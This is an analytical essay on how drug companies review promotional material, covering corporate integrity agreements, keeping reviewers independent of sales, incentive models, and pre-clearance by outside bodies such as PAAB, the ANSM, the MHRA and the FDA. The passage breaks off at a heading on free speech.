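In *Corporate Integrity Agreements*, Reuben Guttman, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, studies nine agreements signed between 2003 and 2010, including Pfizer's. Guttman objects that each left compliance to an officer the company had appointed, and argues that the agreements too often relied on this insider to be as objective as a third party. Some even let marketing staff help monitor compliance.

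Pfizer's agreement allowed only lawyers and compliance staff to accompany representatives on their visits. But it let "Pfizer personnel or outside personnel" audit promotional talks, and did not require these auditors to work outside marketing. QOL's agreement required independent monitors for the talks as well.

Guttman wrote that the agreements did not address bonus plans that reward off-label promotion, but Pfizer's did. It also required Pfizer to hire outside organisations to review its systems, and the inspector general could repeat their work at Pfizer's expense if the results looked unreliable. Guttman wanted a monitor with a duty to investigate whistleblowers' claims, which these organisations did not have.

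Later agreements met several of the objections. According to Policy and Medicine's *Johnson and Johnson Corporate Integrity Agreement*, agreements signed since 2011 have routinely separated marketing staff from compliance monitoring and dealt with bonuses and the choice of outside speakers. GlaxoSmithKline's 2012 agreement, part of a $3 billion settlement, went further by ending the link between representatives' pay and the volume they sold and by introducing clawbacks, which let a company take back pay from executives after misconduct. Johnson & Johnson's agreement, signed in October 2013, also required clawbacks.

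HHS-OIG published compliance guidance for drug manufacturers in 2003, and Policy and Medicine describes the agreements as largely enforcing behaviour that this guidance suggested. Companies could choose whether to follow the guidance, but the agreements came with penalties. By the time of the Johnson & Johnson settlement, the agreements had become close to an industry standard, at least for companies that prosecutors had caught. Thirteen of the fifteen largest drug companies had been under one at some point in the previous year.

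The penalties for breaching a settlement deter companies less than the settlement itself. Guttman found that a breach typically cost $2,500 a day, or about $900,000 a year. Bextra's sales in 2004 were $1.3 billion, according to PsychiatryOnline, or about $3.6 million a day. The inspector general can also exclude a company from federal health programmes for a serious breach, which would be devastating. But officials are reluctant to exclude a large company, as the company knows, because exclusion could leave patients without drugs they need.

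### Pfizer's successive agreements

If these agreements worked well, companies should seldom need a second one. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Settlement Means New Oversight; Does It Mean A New Marketing Plan?* (2009) suggested that the government might be hoping "the third time's the charm". Pfizer signed another agreement in 2018, which the HHS inspector general's website lists as *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Pfizer Inc. (#4)*.

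The number of agreements alone makes the remedy look worse than it was, because the agreements dealt with different things. The May 2004 agreement followed the Neurontin case, in which Warner-Lambert had broken the law before Pfizer bought it. *Big Penalties for Big Pharma*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), notes that Pfizer still accepted responsibility and agreed to set up compliance systems to prevent a repetition. The agreement required Pfizer to adopt clear policies on off-label promotion but did not define which activities were allowed, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Will Monitor Off-Label Drug Use And Report To IG*.

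The illegal promotion of Bextra went on for almost a year after that agreement, which is the most damaging part of the record. Pfizer had just paid heavily for the same kind of offence and should not have needed that long to stop, even though new policies take time to reach a sales force. Officials and legal experts told the Los Angeles Times (*Officials*) that the 2009 penalties were so large partly because Pfizer had broken its earlier promise.

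The 2018 agreement arose from claims that Pfizer had used a foundation to cover Medicare patients' share of the cost of three of its drugs, which prosecutors treated as a kickback. Pfizer paid $23.85 million to resolve the claims. A review committee would not normally see such payments, so the case is not evidence about promotional review. The numbering also implies that Pfizer signed no new agreement over promotion between 2009 and 2018. The public record does not show whether the 2009 terms worked or Pfizer broke the rules again without being caught.

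Shareholders sued Pfizer's board in 2009, and a federal court in New York let the case go ahead, citing the company's earlier agreements as a sign that the directors might have failed in their duties. Policy and Medicine contrasts this with a similar suit against the board of Johnson & Johnson, which had no agreement at the time. A New Jersey court dismissed that suit. Directors who receive regular compliance reports have good reason to read them, because they will find it hard to claim ignorance later.

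### QOL's emails

The FDA sent QOL an untitled letter on 26 May 2026, when the company's agreement had been in force for about eighteen months. The letter concerned two promotional emails to doctors, one about children and one about adults. The emails included the question "Do you have patients suffering with unresolved IBS-like symptoms", then suggested CSID as the explanation and Sucraid as something to try.

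The FDA thought QOL's promotional emails implied that Sucraid could treat IBS. Fierce Pharma's *FDA issues untitled letter after finding ‘eye-catching graphics’ in promotional emails* noted that prosecutors had also accused QOL of promoting the drug for IBS in the case it settled in 2024. The emails included the approved use, but at the bottom, in small plain type, after colourful graphics. QOL had also left out the risk of severe allergic reactions and a warning that the drug can raise blood sugar in people with diabetes.

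QOL has a plausible defence on the first point. CSID and IBS have overlapping symptoms, so a doctor could mistake one for the other, and asking about patients whose symptoms persist is a sensible way to find the people Sucraid is meant for. Leaving out the allergic reactions would be harder to defend, since any reviewer who compared the emails with the label should have noticed the omission.

The agreement gave QOL 120 days to adopt its review policy, so the policy should have been in place for over a year by the time of the letter. It is unclear who approved the emails, whether that person reported to someone in sales, or whether the emails were reviewed at all, so we can't conclude that the loose review clause was to blame. But the episode shows that a company can have a compliance officer, board resolutions and an outside review organisation and still send an email that raises the same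 issue it recently paid $47 million to settle.

A rule about content might have helped more. Lilly's judgment with the states required material that led with symptoms to state the approved use clearly and conspicuously nearby. Even a junior reviewer with no independence could have applied that rule to QOL's emails, and a marketer would have struggled to argue with it.

An untitled letter is also weaker evidence of a bad process than it used to be, because the FDA now sends so many. The law firm Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) lists ten that the agency's promotion office posted in the second quarter of 2026. One went to Pfizer over Facebook videos for the lymphoma drug Adcetris. The FDA made a similar complaint, that the videos implied a broader use than the label allowed and gave the full approved use only at the end. Pfizer's last known agreement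 was a five-year one from 2018, so the company was probably no longer under one. Two letters are far too few to compare companies with and without agreements, but nothing in them suggests that QOL's agreement made much difference to its emails.

QOL responded quickly, and on 23 July 2026 the FDA wrote that the company appeared to have addressed the violations. Most companies would have had nothing more to do, but QOL also had to send HHS-OIG a copy of the original letter within 30 days and report how the case ended. Under the agreement, the outside review organisation must examine additional items if required, so HHS-OIG could presumably have it find out how the emails were approved.

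## Keeping reviewers apart from sales: reporting lines, pay and appeals

QOL's agreement did not require the company to keep its reviewers apart from sales. A company that wants that separation has to design it, which means settling six questions:

- Who hires, assesses and dismisses the reviewer?
- What does the reviewer's bonus depend on?
- Who pays for the review?
- Does one refusal block publication?
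- Who settles a deadlock?
- Does anyone keep a record when a manager overrules a reviewer?

Changing the reporting line normally deals only with hiring, assessment and dismissal. Commercial pressure can return through any of the others.

### Hiring, assessment and dismissal

Suppose the medical reviewer of the heart-tablet leaflet reports to the head of the brand, and has just refused the claim "Cuts heart attacks by a third". The head of the brand writes the reviewer's appraisal in December, and can easily include "struggles to find solutions". The reviewer knows this when the leaflet arrives in March, and may feel pressure to approve the claim even if nobody makes a threat.

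Having the reviewer report to the chief medical officer instead of to sales mostly removes sales' influence over the reviewer, unless the chief medical officer bases the reviewer's appraisal on the brand team's opinion. Pharmaceutical Executive's *How to Improve Life Sciences Promotional Review Committees Using Service Operations Principles* describes review as a service that the clinical, legal and regulatory departments provide to marketing and the whole company, and aims to make marketing more satisfied with it. Marketers can tell whether reviewers meet deadlines and explain themselves clearly, but they are poor judges of whether a refusal was right, because they wanted the piece approved.

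EU law allows a company to put its scientific service under the head of marketing. Italian law, however, requires the service to be independent of marketing and drug representatives to report to it, as the Italian medicines agency, AIFA, explained in its March 2021 letter, *riscontro nota “Segnalazione condotta e richiesta di parere”*. AIFA's *Domande & Risposte* (2025) places responsibility for lawful advertising first on the company and then on the head of the service, who therefore has a personal reason to use that independence.

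It is unclear how far companies comply. FEDAIISF (2026), the federation of Italian drug representatives, complains that companies put scientific information under the sales directorate anyway. The federation speaks for the employees concerned, so it is not neutral. It had complained earlier that most companies were sending outside consultants along on visits to doctors to collect marketing data, and AIFA replied in its letter that the law gives such people no role in the visits. If that complaint was accurate, marketing was using consultants to get around the reporting line.

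France protects the individual more directly. Each drug company must have a "responsible pharmacist", who supervises advertising as well as manufacturing and distribution. This pharmacist must approve the hiring of assistant pharmacists, and the company must consult the pharmacist before dismissing one (French Business Law, *Article R5124-36 of the French Public Health Code*). Responsible pharmacists who lose the post can ask the pharmacists' professional body for an opinion on whether they failed in their duties (French Business Law, *Article R5124-37 of the French Public Health Code*). The article doesn't provide for reinstatement, but a favourable opinion would help the pharmacist find other work and would embarrass the company.

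An American reviewer has less legal protection. In *Booker v. Pfizer* (2017), a federal appeal court held that the False Claims Act does not protect employees from retaliation for complaining about regulatory violations unless they complain specifically about false claims for payment, according to *First Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment for Defendant* (2017) by Ropes & Gray, which defended Pfizer. The Act would therefore probably not protect a reviewer for writing "this photograph suggests an off-label use".

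Some state laws are more generous. AstraZeneca fired Suzanne Ivie, a sales manager who had warned the company about off-label marketing, and in June 2021 a jury awarded her $2.4 million under Oregon's whistleblower law. She won again on appeal in May 2023, according to The Employment Law Group's *Former AstraZeneca Sales Manager Wins $2.4 Million Verdict in Retaliation Case* (2021). Still, the chance of winning such an award years later would persuade few reviewers who depend on their salaries to risk their jobs by rejecting a leaflet.

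Someone other than a reviewer's own manager may have the power to dismiss the reviewer. Sharon Gennick, who administered Amgen's grant programme, alleged that the company fired her for refusing to fund a doctor's lupus research from a budget meant for rheumatoid arthritis. According to Courthouse News, she claimed that a vice president had repeatedly demanded the money because the doctor was one of the biggest prescribers of an Amgen product. These are only allegations, but they show why a company should require someone outside the commercial chain to agree before it dismisses a reviewer, whatever the official reason.

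### Bonuses

A reviewer whose bonus depends on the tablet's sales has the same incentives as the brand manager, though weaker ones. A bonus based on the whole company's profit is less of a problem in a firm with thirty products, because one headline hardly affects that profit. In a firm with one product, both a profit bonus and company shares are almost the same as a sales bonus.

Bonuses for speed also encourage reviewers to approve material, though this is easier to overlook. Approving a leaflet takes a minute, whereas refusing it means writing an objection, attending a meeting and reading a second draft. Reviewers paid by the number of pieces they finish therefore earn more by approving. A fixed salary would be better, or the company could have a senior reviewer from another product reassess a sample of decisions and base any bonus on the result.

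When US prosecutors decide how to treat a company under investigation, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to compare compliance staff's pay and rank with those of other departments, find out who assesses the staff's performance, and check whether working on compliance helps a career. The document covers compliance departments in general, not promotional review, but a company could apply the same questions to its review committee. It has a reason to, because effective compliance programmes remained central to favourable treatment under the department's March 2026 enforcement policy, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

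### Who pays for the review

Reviewers also depend on whoever controls their budget. If the brand team pays for reviewers' hours, it can cut those hours just before a launch, when it has most to gain from a quick review. A reviewer with forty pieces due on Friday will miss problems even if nobody interferes with any decision. Under the Justice Department's guidance, prosecutors consider whether the company has refused compliance staff's requests for resources, and whether it spends much more on technology for finding sales opportunities than on technology for detecting risks.

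The budget matters even more when the company buys review from outside. In Gottlieb and Overton's survey, 8% of respondents (about three companies) said contractors handled medical review, and 2% (about one company) used an outsourced firm. Companies also buy legal review. The law firm Epstein Becker Green sat temporarily on one company's review committee while the company prepared to launch its first drug (*Promotional Material Review for Pharmaceutical Company*, 2019).

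An outside lawyer gets no sales bonus and is not hoping to be promoted at the drug company. But the lawyer's firm would presumably like to be hired again, so if the brand team signs the contract, the lawyer has a reason to please that team. Most of this pressure would go away if the general counsel hired the firm, paid it from a separate budget and decided whether to renew the contract.

### Refusals and deadlocks

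If a committee decides by majority vote and marketing has one of the four votes, marketing needs to persuade only two of the three reviewers. The medical reviewer may be the only one who understands why a trial doesn't support a promotional claim, and can still be outvoted. Allowing any reviewer to block publication prevents this.

The brand team may then look for a different reviewer, a practice common enough in Britain to be known as "signatory shopping". Rina Newton, who has worked with the UK code for more than 20 years, warns against it in pharmaphorum's *10 tips for successful modern signatories* and recommends regular meetings where signatories agree on a consistent approach. Meetings would help, but a rule sending refused pieces back to the reviewer who refused them would be harder to get round.

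The brand team can also appeal. Lawson and Lutsky's "neutral party" for deadlocks is a senior decision maker, but the head of the business unit is also senior and has the largest sales target. If appeals go to that person, reviewers will soon learn which objections survive and stop raising the others, so the company may see very few appeals and conclude that its committee is working well.

HHS-OIG's 2023 general compliance guidance offers a better principle for choosing who hears appeals. Corporate Compliance Insights' *OIG Compliance Program Guidance* reports that, under the guidance, a compliance officer should have no other duties that might impair their ability to identify and raise risks. The officer should also not report to the legal or financial departments, according to Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023). Pfizer's and QOL's agreements included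 the same restriction. The guidance is only advice, and some organisations ignore it. Legal counsel oversees the compliance officer in 15% of organisations, according to Kusserow's *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* (2023).

By the same reasoning, nobody with a sales target should decide disputes about promotional material. The chief medical officer could decide the scientific ones, and the compliance officer could decide the rest.

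In France, if a company's responsible pharmacist and its management disagree about how to apply public-health rules, the pharmacist must inform the head of the national medicines agency. An executive who wants to overrule the pharmacist therefore has to expect to hear from the regulator. The pharmacist can also truthfully say that reporting the dispute is mandatory. But reporting a dispute over one headline is a drastic step, so pharmacists may give way on small points to avoid it.

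### Recording who overruled whom

An executive who overrules a reviewer by telephone takes very little risk, because the call leaves no record. If the FDA objects to the leaflet a year later, the file shows that it went through review, and the reviewer may be blamed for approving it. A signed note of the objection, the decision and the reasons makes clear that the executive was responsible. The board can also use these notes to see whether one brand accounts for most of the overrulings.

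Newton says that a company's reasons for approving a piece should be identical to the defence it would offer if somebody complained, and that the approval system should record them. This useful test rules out "We need this for the launch" as a reason.

Companies have a reason not to keep such notes, since prosecutors and patients' lawyers may one day read them. But prosecutors also notice missing records. Under the Justice Department's guidance, they ask how the company responded when compliance staff raised concerns, and whether it stopped or modified any deals as a result. A company with no records would struggle to answer convincingly.

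### The reviewer's incentives in figures

A simple model shows how these controls work together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, about a reviewer who cares only about personal gain. (Most real reviewers have consciences.) This reviewer approves a claim when

sV + d > pc

where:

- V is the claim's sales value, here $20 million.
- s is the reviewer's share of it. At 0.01%, the claim adds $2,000 to the reviewer's bonus.
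- d is the career cost of refusing, here $5,000, perhaps in the form of a smaller pay rise.
- p is the chance of getting caught if the claim is published, here 2%.
- c is what getting caught would cost the reviewer personally, here $100,000.

The left side comes to $7,000 and the right side to $2,000, so the doubtful claim passes. Harm to patients affects the result only if it makes getting caught more likely or more expensive.

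Abolishing the sales bonus would not be enough, because the $5,000 career cost of rejecting the claim still exceeds the $2,000 expected penalty for approving it. Stricter enforcement could solve the problem without separating reviewers from sales, but the chance of getting caught would have to rise from 2% to more than 7%. For a claim worth $200 million, it would have to exceed 25%, because the reviewer's share would be $20,000. In this model, the pressure to approve a claim increases with its value to the company.

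Setting both s and d to zero makes the reviewer refuse the doubtful claim, but also every other claim that carries any risk for the reviewer. If a sound, useful claim has a 0.1% chance of getting the reviewer into trouble, approving it costs the reviewer an expected $100 and brings no personal benefit, so the reviewer refuses it and doctors never hear about it.

| Claim and arrangement | Gain from approving | Expected cost | Decision |
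|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful claim, with sales bonus and career cost | $7,000 | $2,000 | Approve |
| Doubtful claim, with career cost only | $5,000 | $2,000 | Approve |
| Doubtful claim, with neither | $0 | $2,000 | Refuse |
| Sound claim, with neither | $0 | $100 | Refuse |
| Sound claim, where a groundless refusal costs $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 | Approve |

The last row shows a solution. Someone outside the commercial chain, such as the chief medical officer, checks a sample of refusals and counts the groundless ones against the reviewer in the appraisal. If the expected cost of a groundless refusal is $1,000, the reviewer approves the sound claim, but refusing the doubtful claim still costs nothing because that refusal was justified. By contrast, the brand manager's version of d applies to every refusal, justified or not.

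This only works if the chief medical officer can tell which refusals are groundless, so reviewers have to give written reasons. Newton describes the "old-school signatory" who works with headphones in and will "reject without reason". Such a reviewer may be independent of sales and still be bad at the job. An appeal to the chief medical officer also helps, because it lets a marketer with a sound claim contest a refusal.

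Delay can have the same effect as refusal, and leaves less of a record. ProPharma (2024), a consultancy, recommends setting a time limit for each type of review and writing down when and how a disagreement goes to somebody more senior. If pieces are approved automatically when the time runs out, the brand team can submit sixty in the week before a launch and wait for the limit to pass. An overdue review should go to the reviewer's manager instead.

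The formula also assumes that refusing protects the reviewer. If an executive can overrule the refusal and nobody records it, the reviewer may pay the $5,000 and still be exposed to the $100,000. A selfish reviewer would then not object.

### The argument for separation

The argument for keeping reviewers apart from sales rests on the premise that what sells and what is fair sometimes differ. Many practitioners play this down. Lawson and Lutsky write that everyone on the committee has the same core objective, "optimizing commercial success while keeping the company safe". Porzio, Bromberg & Newman want a review process that will "efficiently further commercial success", and advise legal reviewers to choose which issues to contest.

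This is partly right. A company probably does better over ten years with honest advertising, and a committee whose members regard one another as enemies will do poor work. Much of the advice is about manners. But "keeping the company safe" means safe from regulators and lawsuits, and a misleading claim that nobody is likely to catch meets that standard. A reviewer who sincerely accepted commercial success as the goal would have to approve such a claim. In Lawson and Lutsky's answers to questions from practitioners, members of a good committee know the line between helpful feedback and "interfering with meeting the team's objectives", but any refusal crosses that line if the objective is to publish the headline.

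Pharmaceutical Executive's *Promotional Review Committees* argues that committees need a relatively high degree of autonomy, and that the integrity of the review may suffer without it.

The argument also assumes that pay and career prospects influence a reviewer's judgement when a claim is open to interpretation. Most reviewers have professional standards of their own, and few would approve an outright lie. The risk is in arguable cases, where experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that people favour their own interests without noticing. Newton, who is sympathetic to marketers, concedes that it can be hard to resist internal pressure.

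Supporters of separation also have to assume that fear of punishment does not cancel out this influence. It might if regulators caught most misleading claims and punished the people who approved them. But the FDA usually writes to the company, often after the piece has had its effect, and the PMCPA's reprimand of Sanofi named no signatory. The company has a real interest in obeying the law, but that interest has only a very weak effect on an individual reviewer.

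The last premise is that separation costs less than the bad approvals it prevents, and this is where the best objections apply.

Reviewers who are kept apart from sales still need to know the product. In a 2007 case brought by Pfizer against AstraZeneca, somebody had entered guidelines into AstraZeneca's approval system in a way that left the signatories unable to see what the author intended, or led them to misunderstand it, according to pharmaphorum. The ruling called such flaws unacceptable. More distance from the brand team would have made this mistake more likely. But the signatories lacked information, and a reviewer can get that by reading the marketing plan and attending the concept meeting, without reporting to the head of the brand. Gottlieb and Overton suggest a central team of reviewers within medical affairs, which would be more consistent across products. Its reviewers might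 also know each product less well, so a company would want the same person to stay with a drug for a few years.

Separating reviewers from sales can also slow the work, especially if an appeal has to wait for a chief medical officer who is travelling. Deadlines, deputies and early discussion help, but some delay will remain, and patients lose out if the delayed leaflet describes a real improvement in treatment. For most promotional material, though, a week's delay loses the company some sales but affects patients very little, since doctors can already read the label and the published trial.

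Marketers are also right that they belong in review meetings, but they don't need a vote there or a say in the reviewer's appraisal. Reviewers need to be able to defend their position in these discussions, and companies rarely prepare them for it. In Gottlieb and Overton's survey, only 7.7% reported training in negotiation, a skill marketers presumably practice often.

The case for taking reviewers out of the commercial reporting line seems strong if these drawbacks are manageable, as they should be in a large company. It is weaker in a company of thirty people, because the chief medical officer may be the only person who understands the drug and may also own 3% of the business.

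### The chief executive

Even in a large company, review is not separate from sales at the highest level. The chief medical officer and the compliance officer usually report to the chief executive, who answers to shareholders for revenue and can replace either of them.

The case of the Japanese company Astellas shows how much this can matter. *Failure of Responsive Regulation?* (Mulinari, Davis and Ozieranski, 2021) uses the PMCPA's case reports to reconstruct what happened at its European subsidiary. In February 2014, Astellas Europe paid more than 100 doctors to attend a meeting in Milan, supposedly to get their advice on the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide. At the time, the drug was approved only for men whose disease had progressed during or after chemotherapy, but the meeting promoted it for men who had not had chemotherapy. An email sent on the company's behalf had asked national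 offices to nominate doctors with the potential to be "local product champions".

Company staff raised concerns in November 2013, and Astellas Europe said it had then sent out proper selection criteria. By that time the national offices had already nominated their doctors, and none replaced any of them.

After a doctor complained in January 2015, an employee of Astellas's oncology business unit, presumably part of the commercial chain, warned a manager that the company's reply to the PMCPA might not be complete and truthful. The manager passed this on to the very senior managers who were drafting the reply, and they misled the PMCPA anyway. A lawyer's report commissioned by the Japanese headquarters found that staff thought business concerns prevailed over compliance, and that nobody suffered consequences for breaches. The ABPI suspended Astellas for a year in 2016 and then for another year.

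No reporting line inside Astellas's European business would have helped much, because its leaders were the problem. Astellas had moved compliance into the legal department and told the PMCPA this was an improvement. When the full facts emerged, it announced that compliance would no longer be managed locally. That makes sense if the problem is confined to Europe, but it would not restrain a chief executive in Tokyo who wanted the same sales.

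France requires the pharmacist to be a senior officer of the company. The pharmacist also takes part in any board deliberations that affect the pharmacist's duties, according to the Ordre national des pharmaciens, the professional body. Under French Business Law's Article R5124-34, even a board chair who is also the chief executive can hold the post. A pharmacist of that rank is very hard to overrule, but is also responsible for the company's revenue.

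A company could instead let reviewers appeal to non-executive directors with no sales targets. These directors meet too seldom to settle disputes about ordinary leaflets, but they could hear the rare case in which the chief executive wants to overrule a reviewer's refusal. They would still be acting on behalf of shareholders, who also gain from the sales.

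## Review by regulators and other outside bodies

A regulator or an industry board can refuse a promotional piece without worrying about the drug's sales. But others still pay these outside reviewers and appoint their leaders.

Some outside bodies see material before publication. The effect of a refusal varies a great deal:

| Reviewer | What it reviews in advance | Who pays | What a refusal does |
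|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's advertising board | Material for health professionals | The company, per piece | Withholds the board's approval and logo |
| France's medicines agency | Advertising of medicines to professionals and the public | The company, per application | Makes publication illegal |
| UK medicines regulator | Early advertising for some new medicines | The regulator, largely from industry fees | Stops the company using the piece until it makes changes |
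| FDA, accelerated approval | All promotional material for these drugs | The FDA | No formal veto, but misleading material can cost the drug its approval |
| FDA, television | Any commercial it asks to see | The FDA | Mostly produces recommendations |
| FDA, voluntary requests | Whatever the company sends | The FDA | Produces advice |

### Canada's advertising board

Canada's board, PAAB, is a non-profit funded by the fees companies pay for its reviews. According to PAAB's *Our Organization*, it is the only body whose advance review of advertising to health professionals Health Canada, the national regulator, recognises. A brand team therefore can't take a refused leaflet to a more lenient board, as it might to a more lenient signatory in Britain.

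If the maker of the heart tablet wanted to use its leaflet in Canada, it would pay PAAB a base fee of $443 for one language or $512 for English and French. PAAB normally gives its first answer in ten days. A two-day answer costs three times as much. PAAB's *Fee Schedule* says the fee covers the review, not acceptance, so PAAB earns the same base fee whether or not it accepts the leaflet.

When PAAB objects, the company revises the leaflet and resubmits it until PAAB approves it or the company gives up. Reviewers have little time for each piece. In 2016 PAAB completed more than 7,700 reviews, and the following year it had 14 reviewers. That works out at about 550 reviews each, or more than two every working day.

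PAAB has limited power over a company that ignores it. If it finds material that breaks its code, it asks the company to suspend distribution until the material is cleared. Alves, Lexchin and Mintzes (2018), in *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*, point out that the system is voluntary and has no significant sanctions, although every member of the main association of research-based companies has agreed to follow the code. Health Canada keeps its legal powers but seems reluctant to use them. In parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca, a doctor described complaining to PAAB about advertisements that could harm patients. PAAB usually referred such cases to Health Canada, which replied that it lacked the resources to monitor every statement.

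Critics also object to who sits on PAAB's board. Alves and colleagues counted 5 of 13 members from associations that benefit directly from drug advertising, and noted that most of the others received industry money. The board now has 14 people: a chair, a vice-chair and one representative from each of twelve organisations. Four of these organisations represent manufacturers, one represents communications agencies, and one represents medical publishers, which sell advertising space. The other six represent doctors, dentists, pharmacists, nurse practitioners, patients and consumers. Health Canada attends as an observer.

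PAAB describes this as a balance between industry and everyone else, and calls its advance review ["self-regulation"]. Changing the code takes a two-thirds majority, so the industry half can block tighter rules but needs votes from the other half to weaken them.

The board's membership probably matters less for an individual leaflet, because PAAB's staff do the reviewing and no single company controls their pay. Companies also compete, and a maker of generic drugs does not want its rivals to exaggerate, but they share an interest in lenient rules and quick answers.

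The advice PAAB sells is a newer source of pressure. In early 2026 PAAB was promoting paid consultations, including some that clients can buy during a review, and was looking for sponsors for its fiftieth-anniversary party. Early advice saves everyone time, but a reviewer may find it awkward to reject a claim that a colleague has just been paid to help shape. Co-creation inside a company has the same weakness.

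### France and the Mediator scandal

In France a company may not advertise a medicine to health professionals until the national medicines agency, the ANSM, has granted an authorisation called a *visa*. Companies apply during fixed periods of the year, and the agency can later suspend or withdraw a visa.

In response to the Mediator scandal, the French parliament passed a law on 29 December 2011 requiring advance authorisation for drug advertising to professionals. Previously, companies only had to file a copy with the agency within eight days of first using it, much as American companies file with the FDA. Advertising to the public already needed a visa before the scandal.

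Servier sold Mediator from 1976 for overweight people with diabetes, and doctors also widely prescribed it as an appetite suppressant. It damaged heart valves, and estimates of the deaths it caused range from about 500 to 2,000. The agency did not suspend it until November 2009. The 2011 law also banned advertising for any medicine whose benefits and risks the agency is reassessing because of a safety signal. That ban might have helped more with Mediator than the visa would have, because a leaflet can match the label even when the agency should already have changed the label.

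In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of manslaughter and aggravated deception. It also fined the French medicines agency €303,000 for negligence. The law had given a stronger power of refusal to an agency that had failed to act for years, even though it was independent of Servier's sales department.

### The UK regulator's check on new medicines

The MHRA vets advertising in advance only where it sees more risk. It usually asks for the first advertisements for a medicine with a new active substance. It may also ask when a medicine moves from prescription to pharmacy sale, or when a company's earlier advertising broke the rules. The vetting normally lasts no more than a few months. After that, the company's signatories review its advertising without the MHRA.

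This seems a sensible use of a small staff. Doctors know least about a medicine at its launch, and Gottlieb and Overton found that most companies add no medical reviewers then. Later pieces also tend to reuse the launch claims, so correcting an error at launch helps keep it out of them.

The appeal board of the industry's code authority can make a company that has breached the code submit material for "pre-vetting" at the company's expense. This is a separate power, though it is easily confused with the one above. According to PMCPA's *Code of Practice Appeal Board*, the authority can examine the material but cannot approve it. A signatory still has to certify it.

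### The American exceptions

For drugs with accelerated approval, 21 CFR 314.550 requires companies to submit promotional material to the FDA in advance. The rule does not require the FDA's consent, so a company could legally go ahead after an objection. Doing so would be reckless, because the FDA can withdraw an accelerated approval for false or misleading promotion.

Under 21 U.S.C. 353c, which Congress passed in 2007, the FDA may require a company to submit a television commercial for a drug at least 45 days before broadcast, as a script, a storyboard or a finished video. For the most part, the FDA can only recommend changes. However, it can require the commercial to disclose a serious risk if omitting it would make the commercial false or misleading, and to state when the drug was approved, for up to two years after approval.

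The FDA has this power but doesn't use it for every commercial. In February 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Roger Marshall urged it to require advance submission of certain weight-loss advertisements before the Super Bowl, according to Mondaq's *FDA Pushes For Broader Powers*. King & Spalding's *Pharmaceutical advertising in the USA* says companies with past violations may have to clear their advertisements first, as Pfizer did for television after settling with the states.

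Otherwise a company can ask for comments voluntarily. Congress tried to speed up these voluntary reviews for television advertisements by letting companies pay for them. The U.S. Code's *Fees relating to advisory review of prescription-drug television advertising* required the FDA to collect fees from the 2008 fiscal year, and the average expected fee reported in Citeline's *Pay TV* was about $400,000 per participant. The programme never started, because Congress did not subsequently authorise the FDA to collect the money. It would have given the FDA more reviewers, but also an income that depended on companies finding its advice worth buying.

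### The FDA's campaign from September 2025

For nearly everything else, the FDA relies on correcting material after it is published. It had almost stopped doing so by 2024, when it sent drug companies no warning letters and only five untitled letters. On 9 September 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum on misleading drug advertisements, and the FDA announced a "crackdown" the same day.

Counts of the letters vary, mostly because people counted different things. The FDA mentioned "thousands" of letters and about 100 "cease-and-desist" letters. According to Health Law Advisor's *HHS, FDA Target Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertising*, the thousands were general notices to every company with an approved drug, so they did not accuse any particular company. The "cease-and-desist" letters were ordinary warning and untitled letters. Manatt's *FDA Releases Enforcement Letters Related to DTC Advertising*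 (2025) notes that some went to telehealth firms and to compounding pharmacies, which mix their own versions of drugs.

*FDA's Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters* (Levy and Wicks, 2025) reports that the FDA had posted 75 of them a week later, 40 untitled letters and 35 warning letters. Mintz's figure of about 65 covers only letters to drug manufacturers on that one day, and Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion* (2026) similarly gives "over 60". Hogan Lovells' *FDA targets direct to consumer prescription drug advertising* reports more than 100 letters to manufacturers in September, but that count probably includes letters to telehealth firms and pharmacies. Overall, about 100 letters probably made specific accusations, and around 65 of those went to makers of approved drugs.

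Even the count of 40 untitled letters overstates the number of problems, because the FDA sent several letters about some products where it would once have sent one. The letters concerned only 29 drugs.

About 80% of the untitled letters concerned television, according to Hogan Lovells. The FDA objected to quick scene changes and music during the list of risks, and to scenes of happy, active patients that made a drug seem to do more than treat the disease. Some complaints look well founded. The comedian Kenan Thompson, Phathom Pharmaceuticals' paid spokesman, mentioned in interviews that he took its drug Voquezna but gave no information about its risks.

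Some problems that led to FDA warning letters would have been hard for any review committee to prevent. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received letters over an Oprah Winfrey television special on weight loss in which company representatives appeared. The FDA did not allege that either company had sponsored the programme, but it faulted them for not filing it as promotional material. It also asked them to run corrections in the same media, for about as long and as often as the original had run.

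The letters continued in 2026. Sidley counted at least nine by 9 March and expected more than 50 in the year. In July, Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate "Adequate Provision" Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) also forecast more than 50. The ten letters posted in the second quarter, including the one about QOL's emails, suggest a pace closer to 40 a year, which is still eight times the 2024 total. During the summer the FDA also wrote to Sanofi and Viatris about emails and a television advertisement (RAPS's *FDA issues untitled letters to Sanofi and Viatris for false advertising*).

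The FDA also asked Congress for stronger powers in its budget request for fiscal year 2027. Under the proposal, a drug would count as misbranded if a consumer advertisement for it lacked fair balance and created a misleading impression of the drug's benefits or approved uses, according to Mondaq.

### The proposed rule on broadcast advertising

The other part of the campaign is a planned rule that would require broadcast commercials to include a full summary of side effects. The FDA had scheduled the proposal for December 2026 but does not appear to have published it as of 5 December. In *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, Zywicki (2026) described the rule on 11 November as still in its early stages. The public normally has 60 to 90 days to comment on a proposal, so a final rule is some way off.

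The regulations have allowed advertisers to send viewers elsewhere for the full list since 1969, although the FDA calls this option a "loophole created in 1997". In 1997 the FDA explained how to use it, for instance by giving a website and a toll-free number, and television advertising became practical.

Jason Cober, a consultant who used to work at the FDA, told Eglovitch (*Experts*, 2026) that a drug with very few risks might still fit into a normal commercial. Overall, the FDA expects "a decrease or cessation of product advertising" (quoted by Zywicki).

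### Free speech and the FDA's earlier positions

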